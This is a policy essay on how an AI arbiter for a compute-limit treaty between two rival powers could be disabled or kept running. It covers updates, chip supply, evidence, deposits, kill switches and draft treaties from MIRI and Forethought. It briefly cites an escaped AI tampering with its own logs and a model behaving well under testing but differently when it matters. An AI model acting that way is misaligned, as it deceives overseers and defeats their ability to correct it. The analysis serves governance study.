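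- An AI arbiter needs no appointments, because a model does not retire or die.
- Its mandate need not lapse, because the parties can create it without an end date.
- It can carry out its own rulings, if the parties give it the means.
- Therefore no member can disable it as the United States disabled the Appellate Body.

A mandate without an end date protects a body against a veto on renewal, which is how Russia closed the Syrian inquiry and the North Korean panel. It does not protect against a member that withholds something else the body needs. The Appellate Body's mandate has never lapsed, and the treaty that created it is still in force, but its seats are empty.

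Governments might also refuse to create an AI arbiter on those terms. Finnveden and colleagues themselves warn that a very stable institution with badly chosen goals could be a threat to humanity's whole future. Careful governments would therefore want an off switch. If either party could use it alone, a party that lost a case could shut the arbiter down. Requiring both to agree would prevent this, but the party that was winning could then keep a faulty arbiter running.

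The other two premises take longer to test. Suppose two rival powers, A and B, limit how many AI chips each may use to train new models, and jointly build an arbiter to judge complaints of cheating. Like any enforcement body, the arbiter would need a decision-maker, jurisdiction, money and staff, legal effect for its decisions, and a way to carry them out.

### Updates instead of appointments

The arbiter's first model could serve for years on a single approval, whereas WTO members had to fill or renew a seat about every seven months. But engineers would still have to fix security flaws and update the model to cover chips and training methods developed after A and B signed. The two powers' own AI systems would also keep improving, so by 2035 a model from 2030 would be judging evidence that much more capable systems had prepared, perhaps to fool it.

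Somebody has to approve each update, and neither power would let the other do it alone. If both must agree, each can veto updates, just as the United States vetoes appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. Suppose A invents a training method that the arbiter's model does not recognise as training, so the chips A uses for it no longer count towards the limit. B proposes an update, but A refuses, saying that the new version would add to its obligations. This is nearly the same as the American charge of overreach. The arbiter keeps running and finding that A complies, even though the limit no longer restrains A.

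Using fresh copies of the AI would help only partly. A fresh copy has the original goals, but somebody must tell it what has happened since. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies in different ways and letting some of them advise on how to brief the others. This might keep the goals from drifting, but A and B could still disagree about which facts belong in the briefing.

Agreeing on a replacement model could be harder than agreeing on a judge. A government that backs a judge can only guess how they will rule in ten years, but engineers can test a candidate model on thousands of invented cases before anyone approves it. Each side would know fairly well which version favoured it. The parties could hardly agree to skip the tests, because testing is one of the main reasons to trust an AI arbiter.

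### Chips, electricity and operators

An AI arbiter would run on computers in some state's territory. If that state lost a case, it could have its grid operator disconnect the arbiter's data centre, perhaps on the pretext of a safety inspection. Copies elsewhere would protect a small arbiter quite well, but would do little for one like Consensus-1, which needs most of the world's AI chips and so could not simply move.

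Withholding spare parts would be slower and much less conspicuous. *Introducing Plan A* points out that every company and factory able to design or make advanced AI chips is in the United States, in China, or in a country that one of them can pressure. If a tenth of the arbiter's remaining chips failed each year and one power refused export licences for replacements, about 48 per cent (0.9⁷) would be left after seven years. The arbiter would lose capacity without anyone voting to close it, as the Appellate Body did. It might cope for a while by taking fewer cases or running a smaller model, though A and B would have to approve the smaller model.

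People would also have to guard the buildings, replace the hardware and hold the passwords. Their employers could sanction or recall them, and a foreign government has already caused a lot of trouble for the International Criminal Court's staff. The obvious precaution against sabotage is to require an engineer from each side to be present whenever anyone opens a server. This would prevent either side from tampering with the arbiter alone, but it would make the dependence on staff worse, because A could stop all repairs by calling its engineers home.

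Finnveden and colleagues would answer that AGI could do every job the institution needs done to survive, including repairs. That may well become possible, but the machines doing the repairs would also need parts and electricity, so the institution would still depend on suppliers even if it no longer depended on staff.

### Access to evidence, and the right version

An AI arbiter would need access to evidence as well as legal authority, because it could judge only what it could observe, such as readings from A's data centres, records of chip sales, and the accounts from which someone might have to pay. If A declared one site a military secret and disconnected the sensors, the arbiter would keep its legal powers but could no longer monitor the site. It could still rule against A for refusing access, much as the South China Sea tribunal went ahead without China. But it could not tell B whether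 A was carrying out a forbidden training run there, so B would have to judge the danger for itself.

False evidence could do more damage than missing evidence. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the escaped system had tampered with its own logs before investigators tested it, and human scientists could not interpret the results. Hidden chips raise the same problem on a larger scale. If A owned ten million chips and Plan A's estimate was right, 150,000 could be somewhere the arbiter had never looked, and any finding that A complied would cover only the other 9.85 million.

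Even a well-informed ruling needs legal effect, and an AI arbiter has a weakness here that human judges do not, because there can be several versions of it. A losing government could say that the ruling came from a version it had never approved, or that someone had altered the model since the last inspection. Russia and China rejected the return of UN sanctions on Iran in a similar way, by denying that the notice was valid. Cryptographic signatures could prove which version produced a ruling, which would settle the honest disputes. They could not settle whether that version was properly approved, and the arbiter would have to decide that question itself.

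### Ruling and enforcing

Everything so far applies to an arbiter that only issues rulings. An arbiter that also controls the means of enforcement needs more from its members and has more power over them.

| | Arbiter that only rules | Arbiter that also controls force |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A few data centres, which others could duplicate | Enough to direct weapons, or most of the world's AI chips if it works like Consensus-1 |
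| Updates | An old model gives poor rulings | An old model may lose control of its weapons to a hacker |
| Supplies | Chips and electricity | Also fuel, ammunition, bases and repairs |
| If a member cuts it off | Nobody gets a finding | Nobody gets a finding, and someone may seize the weapons |
| If it makes a mistake | Members can ignore the ruling | Members may be unable to stop it |

An arbiter that only issues rulings does not carry them out, so it does not satisfy the hopeful argument's premise about execution. If it found that A had cheated, B would have to respond, as a winning government does at the WTO. The finding would still be worth having, for the reasons Helfer and Slaughter give, and a small country could get one at little expense, but a powerful loser could defy it.

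Escrow is an intermediate arrangement in which the parties hand over something valuable in advance. A and B could each deposit money, and if one of them breached the agreement, the arbiter could pay its deposit to the other. The account that paid American claims against Iran worked fairly well. But the money would sit in a bank, and a court in the bank's country could order the bank to ignore the arbiter. The deposits would also have to be large, because losing $10 billion would not deter A from cheating if cheating were worth $100 billion.

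The arbiter could instead hold Plan A's kill switches. This would answer part of the critique, because the arbiter would have to make a finding before anything was destroyed, and an angry or confused president could not start the destruction alone. A state could defeat the arrangement by building new data centres without switches in places the arbiter could not inspect, but a false alarm would be worse. *Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that radar can detect a missile launch, while no comparable instrument can detect a dangerous advance in AI, so the arbiter would have to destroy a large part of a country's economy on a judgment that experts might dispute.

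The remaining option is an arbiter with its own weapons. Governments never gave the Security Council the troops it was promised, but suppose A and B did give the arbiter a fleet of armed drones. If the two powers still made the spare parts, A could ground the drones within months by stopping deliveries, leaving the arbiter about as independent as a court whose members had stopped funding it. To avoid this dependence, the arbiter would need its own mines, factories and power stations, and enough force to defend them against A and B together.

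Finnveden and colleagues accept this, since their argument that nobody could disrupt such an institution assumes that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. An arbiter with that much power could not be disabled as the Appellate Body was, so the hopeful argument succeeds for this one design. But A and B would have to agree to create something stronger than both of them, and they could not correct it if they had trained it badly. At San Francisco, the great powers would not join a far weaker body until each of them could stop it from acting.

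## Which protective features would carry over to an AI arbiter

A and B, the two rival powers that limit their AI chips, are more likely to build an arbiter weaker than themselves. Such an arbiter would need rules that stop either power from shutting it down. Seven features have protected human enforcement bodies or helped other states continue those bodies' work, and each has an AI counterpart.

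| Feature | AI counterpart | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Holdover | The last agreed version runs until the parties approve another | Partly: the arbiter stays open but goes out of date |
| Outside appointment | An outsider or a fixed procedure picks the next version | Partly: few outsiders could check a model without help from A or B |
| Reverse consensus | A ruling takes effect unless every party rejects it | Well for small, reversible penalties; badly for large ones |
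| Assets held in advance | Each party deposits money or chips | Well, until one party becomes much richer |
| Continuing jurisdiction | The arbiter keeps its evidence and can judge a party that has left | Partly: it covers past cheating but not future danger |
| Escape clause | A party pays to suspend an obligation for a while | Badly for limits on training; better for some inspections |
| Replacement body | The remaining parties run a copy | Well with many members; badly with two |

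### Choosing the next version

Under a holdover rule, neither A nor B could close the arbiter by refusing an update. Human judges who stay on until someone replaces them eventually die or resign. A stored model does not wear out, but its known security flaws accumulate. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes this problem in a proposal for AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces agreed rules. Designers could protect a fallback version of the rules from later changes, but nobody could then repair a flaw found in that version without the chip users' cooperation.

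The same proposal includes the opposite default, in which a chip stops working unless somebody renews its licence. An arbiter that ran on such licences would be as easy to close as a Security Council panel with a one-year mandate. Holdover is safer for a body that must survive a hostile member, although A will block every update if the old version suits it.

One way to weaken that block is to let a set number of keyholders approve updates, so that no single party decides. This achieves nothing if only A and B hold keys. If three outsiders also hold keys and an update needs four of the five signatures, the outsiders could side with B to pass an update over A's objection, but they could not pass one that both powers opposed.

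Finding those outsiders would be difficult. When Iran and the United States could not agree on a judge, they relied on a Dutch judge to choose one, which required good sense and honesty. Somebody choosing between two models would also have to detect any hidden loyalty to one side, probably with help from experts or AI systems from A or B. In a simpler procedure, each power might submit a candidate, and both would be tested on sealed cases. The model that departed less from earlier rulings would be chosen. That would reward moderate candidates, but it would also preserve the old version's mistakes. A model could also behave well in the test and differently in a case its makers cared about.

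*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers another idea in its study of how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use a large lead in AI to destroy them. Each AI system would help build its successor only if the successor kept the same guarantee. Patell and Guest expect this rule to be extremely hard to implement, and it would suppress the ability to change a system's goals, which engineers need for safety.

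### Rulings that take effect automatically

Reverse consensus would be easy to adopt, since A and B need only write it into their agreement. Software could also carry out some rulings directly, by paying a deposit to the winner or restricting the loser's chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could enforce such restrictions, under rules set by anyone from the owner to a quorum of states. Engineers would still have to solve several technical problems, and early versions might be less secure.

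At the WTO, the losing member still decides whether to change its law, which limits the harm from a bad ruling. An arbiter that restricts chips by itself would not wait for the loser to act, and cheating may be rare enough that even a low error rate would make many of its findings false. Suppose it examines 200 suspicious events a year, catches the two that are real cheating, and wrongly finds cheating in 1 per cent of the other 198. About half its findings of cheating would then be false, and B would have no reason to help A overturn one.

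Patell and Guest face the same difficulty with "automatic degradation", a mechanism that would lock or destroy a country's key assets if that country launched a first strike. They compare it to the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. If governments can halt the mechanism, a very powerful state might use that ability to escape punishment, but if they can't, a false alarm could be disastrous.

A sensible compromise is to make only reversible penalties automatic. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a single national project, suggests simple majorities for reversible decisions and larger ones for decisions that may be irreversible, such as deploying a newly trained model. By the same logic, the arbiter could freeze a tenth of A's deposit at once, but destroying a data centre should require more than the arbiter's own finding.

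Deposits suit an AI arbiter well because software can release them without waiting for the loser to act. But AI could also make a state richer, so that losing its deposit would hurt it less. A deposit of $500 billion is 1.7 per cent of what a $30 trillion economy produces in a year, but 0.17 per cent if AI makes that economy ten times larger. Patell and Guest suggest letting deposits grow with the economy, or depositing things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

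Another weakness is that A could wait until its money was repaid and then cheat, so Patell and Guest prefer computer chips. A could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise. If A attacked B, the host country could destroy the chips, so A would have to attack B and the host at once. This would give the host a good deal of power over A, and A would accept that only if it trusted the host not to invent a violation.

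### Leaving, paying and starting again

An AI arbiter could maintain continuing jurisdiction more easily than the International Criminal Court can, at least as far as evidence goes. Sensors could send signed records to several countries in real time, and A could not take them back when it left. The arbiter could then rule on A's earlier training runs without A's cooperation. But, as with North Korea's nuclear programme, the main danger would be what A did after leaving, and the sensors in A's data centres would presumably stop on the day it left.

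An escape clause that let A exceed the training limit for a fee would be a mistake, as it would be in arms control. A could not reliably undo the breach, since engineers can copy a model's weights and will remember how they trained it. Escape clauses are better suited to inspection duties. For example, A could pay to close a military site to inspectors for 30 days if external power readings showed that the site's chips were off. This would let a government protect a genuine secret without breaking the agreement.

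Software's clearest advantage is that it is easier to replace. The WTO members who rebuilt an appeal stage needed arbitrators, staff and a budget, whereas the remaining members of an AI arbiter could start a copy within days if they had the weights and enough chips. But if the arbiter has only two members, A and B, and A leaves, the copy would be B's own AI system. A would dismiss its findings even more easily than Russia dismisses the reports of the American-led team that monitors North Korea. The copy would also lack A's sensor data.

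Spreading copies widely also has a drawback. If A held a working copy, it could privately test forged records thousands of times until it found some that the arbiter would accept. Members would therefore want to divide the weights among themselves so that nobody could run a copy alone.

### Two treaties from MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, believes that governments must stop AI development well before superintelligence. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used, and require approval for those above 10²². Human officials would judge compliance, but the treaty's principal members, the United States and China, are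 also the most likely parties to an AI arbiter.

The website If Anyone Builds It, in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a version with very different voting rules.

| Decision | Council of the United States and China | Council of 15 states |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect a suspected site | Consensus, so either can protect its own sites | Majority |
| Appoint the head of the technical staff | Consensus | Two-thirds |
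| Keep an emergency change to the limits after 30 days | Consensus | Majority |
| Amend the treaty | Consensus of the two | Any party to the treaty can stop it |

The version with two council members repeats the WTO's mistake of letting one member block appointments. The head of the technical staff serves four years, renewable once. Washington or Beijing could leave the post empty after the first term, because no rule keeps the head in office until a successor is chosen and no outside party can make the appointment. The two governments would also pay the whole regular budget. In the larger council, no single state could leave the post empty, although any six could stop the council from meeting, because ten members have to attend.

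Scher and colleagues explain that a small council can change the rules faster and reflects where AI power lies. They expect major powers to join only if it suits their national interests. The great powers made much the same argument at San Francisco. The larger council would be harder to disable if it existed, but the United States would have to let eight other governments send inspectors to its data centres.

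The two-member draft does have a good default for individual training runs. Any run between the two limits needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, so a disagreement stops it. The default for the limits themselves is worse, because a lower limit lasts only if both governments accept it. The head of the technical staff could lower a limit immediately, but either government could restore it after 30 days. Meanwhile, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for four years, a run at the old limit would achieve what once took 81 times as much computation. A ban on research into better methods is supposed to slow this decline, but it would be much harder to verify than the number of chips.

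The draft relies very little on its own council for enforcement. A finding that the United States or China had broken the rules would need the offender's consent. But any party with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", from sabotage to military strikes on data centres, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues admit that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

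The treaty is hard to disable because if one state paralysed the council, another could still act. But that state would be acting on its own reading of ambiguous evidence, with no neutral finding to persuade the first state or anyone else. The complaints procedure is quick, with an acknowledgement due within 36 hours and an explanation within five days, in the hope that states will wait for it before using force.

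A state that leaves would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips during that time. It would remain subject to protective actions afterwards. On paper, these terms go well beyond continuing jurisdiction, because they cover what the state does after leaving. But a government that wanted to leave in order to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to give up its chips first, so in practice the clause serves as a warning that others may attack.

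### Intelsat for AGI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a draft published by the research organisation Forethought, sets out unusually concrete rules on voting and custody. The rules are for a project to build artificial general intelligence, which is a different job from judging disputes, but the project would depend on its members in most of the same ways as an arbiter would. The draft's author calls it a work in progress and probably wrong in its details.

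The project would have nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that stop training the most advanced models themselves, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent to countries, companies and individuals. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their shares. Major decisions, including what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders.

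The draft would also encrypt the model's weights and divide the key. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which hides the key in a mathematical curve and gives each founder one point on it. The curve can be chosen so that any six points are enough to recover the key, while five reveal nothing about it.

| Action | What it needs | Can the United States stop it alone? | Can the others do it without the United States? |
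|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | More than half the votes | Yes | No, they have at most 48 per cent |
| Major decision | Two-thirds of the votes and six founders | Yes | No |
| Decrypting the weights | Six founders | No | Yes, any six of the other eight |
| Keeping the data centres running, if any founder can use the kill switch | No founder uses it | Yes | No |

If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 per cent of the vote to pass a major decision, and the eight other founders together would have just enough to supply it. Four founders could block a major decision, however few votes they had, because the remaining five would be too few to pass it. Enforcing the project's rules counts as a major decision, so the United States could block enforcement against itself, as a permanent member can at the Security Council.

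The check on the United States is weaker if only voting shares are counted. Before the project sells any of its 23 per cent, or if companies buy it all, only 77 of every 100 shares would carry a vote. The American 52 would then be 67.5 per cent of the votes, more than two-thirds. The rule requiring six founders would be the only restraint on major decisions, and the draft treaty text in the note's appendix omits that rule. Under that text, the United States could choose the AI's goals by itself and decide which other countries deserved benefits.

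The custody rule distributes power differently. Six allies could decrypt the weights over American objections and run the model on the half of the computing power located outside the United States, so the draft in effect includes a replacement body. But the allies would be breaking the project's voting rules and would probably need engineers from an American company. Encryption protects the weights only while nobody is using them. If the model were running in Texas, the US government could seize the building with the decrypted weights inside.

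The kill switches are meant to prevent such a seizure. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to them, but it is unclear whether one leader could act alone. If one could, New Zealand, with perhaps 2 per cent of the votes, could shut down the project after being outvoted. Suppose each of the nine founders had a 1 per cent chance of using the switch in any year, whether from anger, error or outside pressure. The chance of ten years without a shutdown would be 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If three founders had to act in the same year, the annual risk would fall to about one in 12,000. Real governments react to the same events, so the true risk would be higher, but requiring three founders to act would still be much safer than letting one act alone.

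Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept kill switches at all, and offers a milder variant in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. New Zealand could then withdraw its contribution without closing the project. But if the United States seized control, it would keep its own chips even if the other founders destroyed theirs.

### An arbiter that nobody can correct

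Every rule that stops one state from shutting down a sound AI arbiter can also stop another state from shutting down a faulty one, and the result depends on who has the power to shut it down.

| Who can stop the arbiter | It is sound, but A dislikes a ruling | It is faulty and favours A |
|---|---|---|
| Either party alone | A closes it | B closes it |
| Both parties together | It keeps running | It keeps running, because A refuses to stop it |
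| Any three of five outside trustees | It keeps running unless A persuades three of them | It stops if three of them recognise the fault |
| Nobody | It keeps running | It keeps running |

Outside trustees give the best result in both columns if they are competent and A cannot bribe or threaten them. The sanctions on the International Criminal Court show how hard the second condition could be to meet. It might help to let either party suspend penalties for 30 days, after which the penalties would resume unless the trustees extended the pause. The sensors should keep working throughout, or A could use the pause to train a forbidden model.

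Intelsat, the international satellite organisation on which Forethought modelled its draft, offers a precedent for objections that lose force with time. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that from 1964 important decisions needed the support of the United States and of other members with 12.5 per cent of the votes. If they had not agreed after 60 days, the 12.5 per cent threshold fell to 8.5 per cent for some decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans on their own could delay a launch but not prevent it.

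Durability may also keep states from joining. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a warning by the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim that even allies may avoid chips with a remote off switch, for fear of depending on whoever controls it. A rival would be even warier. If no one could stop an arbiter once it was finished, a government that expected to lose from it would have a reason to attack it while it was being built. Supporters can respond by limiting what the arbiter decides, how long its terms last, or which matters a state must submit to it.

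Narrow mandates are the most promising of these features. An arbiter that only counts chips has less room for overreach than one that decides whether a training method is dangerous. Patell and Guest make a similar point about weapons. A missile designed not to enter a rival's airspace needs only its own location, while one designed not to strike first needs a way to determine who started a war. But narrow rules go out of date, and people would still have to negotiate the updates. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that rules for the newest AI would cover technology that even its developers do not fully understand, so purely automatic enforcement may be unattainable for some time.

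Scheduled renegotiation worked at Intelsat. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and promised that members would later negotiate permanent terms. Talks opened in 1969, and the agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent. Forethought's draft copies this approach and requires permanent terms within five years of the first AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

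The timing is much less favourable to the other members than it was in the 1970s. Five years after AGI, the United States might be far stronger than its partners and see no reason to give up votes. Intelsat also dealt with telephone calls and television, so American leaders could accept losing some control. Fixing an arbiter's later terms at the start would be safer. For instance, A's voting share could fall automatically in the tenth year unless everyone agreed to change it. If talks fail, the old terms should stay in force. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends that rules for AI chips expire unless governments renew them. This forces a review, but applied to an arbiter it would let one party close the body by refusing to renew.

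Opt-outs work only if they are very limited. Suppose A could exempt 1 per cent of its ten million chips for secret military work. If these 100,000 chips were as fast as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, then even at half speed they could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than six hours. A better opt-out would exclude a subject, such as the location of nuclear submarines, from the arbiter's jurisdiction but still let the arbiter count every chip.

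### A party that outgrows every rule

So far A has had reasons to care about losing a case. Suppose instead that A's AI systems give it a large enough lead to win any war, replace any supplier and ignore any court. One problem is what Patell and Guest call a power shift, where a penalty that deters A today may be trivial once A is dominant. The other is that A's intentions may change, because new leaders take office or because power changes the old ones.

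Few of the seven features would survive this. The last agreed version could keep ruling against A, but A would ignore it. A could take back its deposits by force, although the holder might destroy them first. Evidence stored abroad would prove to other states that A had broken its promise, but they could do nothing about it. Those states could use their own copies to settle disputes among themselves for as long as A allowed it.

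Only restrictions that A cannot remove after it becomes dominant would help. *International Security Applications* argues that rules built into chips could give weaker states a lasting say, since any new rule would need their signatures. But A might break the protection or manufacture chips without it. Patell and Guest consider making A's AI systems incapable of helping with conquest, or unwilling to do so. B would have to verify this for every powerful system A owned, including hidden ones. And if A's systems could still do general scientific research, their discoveries might give A new weapons anyway.

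Patell and Guest conclude that A will find it very difficult to make a credible promise if its rival, B, is sure both that A will become dominant and that A wants to abuse that dominance. They think real governments will be less certain. In their formal model, B can start a war before A becomes dominant, and will do so if it expects to be destroyed otherwise. If war would do B 20 units of harm and destruction would do 100, B attacks when it thinks the chance of destruction is above 20 per cent. Deposits, inspections and a working arbiter would not stop a dominant A, but if they lower B's estimate from 30 per cent to 15, B holds back. They may need to last only until B catches up.

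That is a reasonable case for an arbiter that could not survive the worst outcome, but it depends on B being unsure. If B saw A's lead widening every month, its estimate would rise again, whatever A had deposited. Scher and colleagues' treaty is meant to prevent this by stopping both powers before either gets far ahead. Its limits would have to take effect while the two powers could still hurt each other, because afterwards the stronger one would have little reason to accept them.
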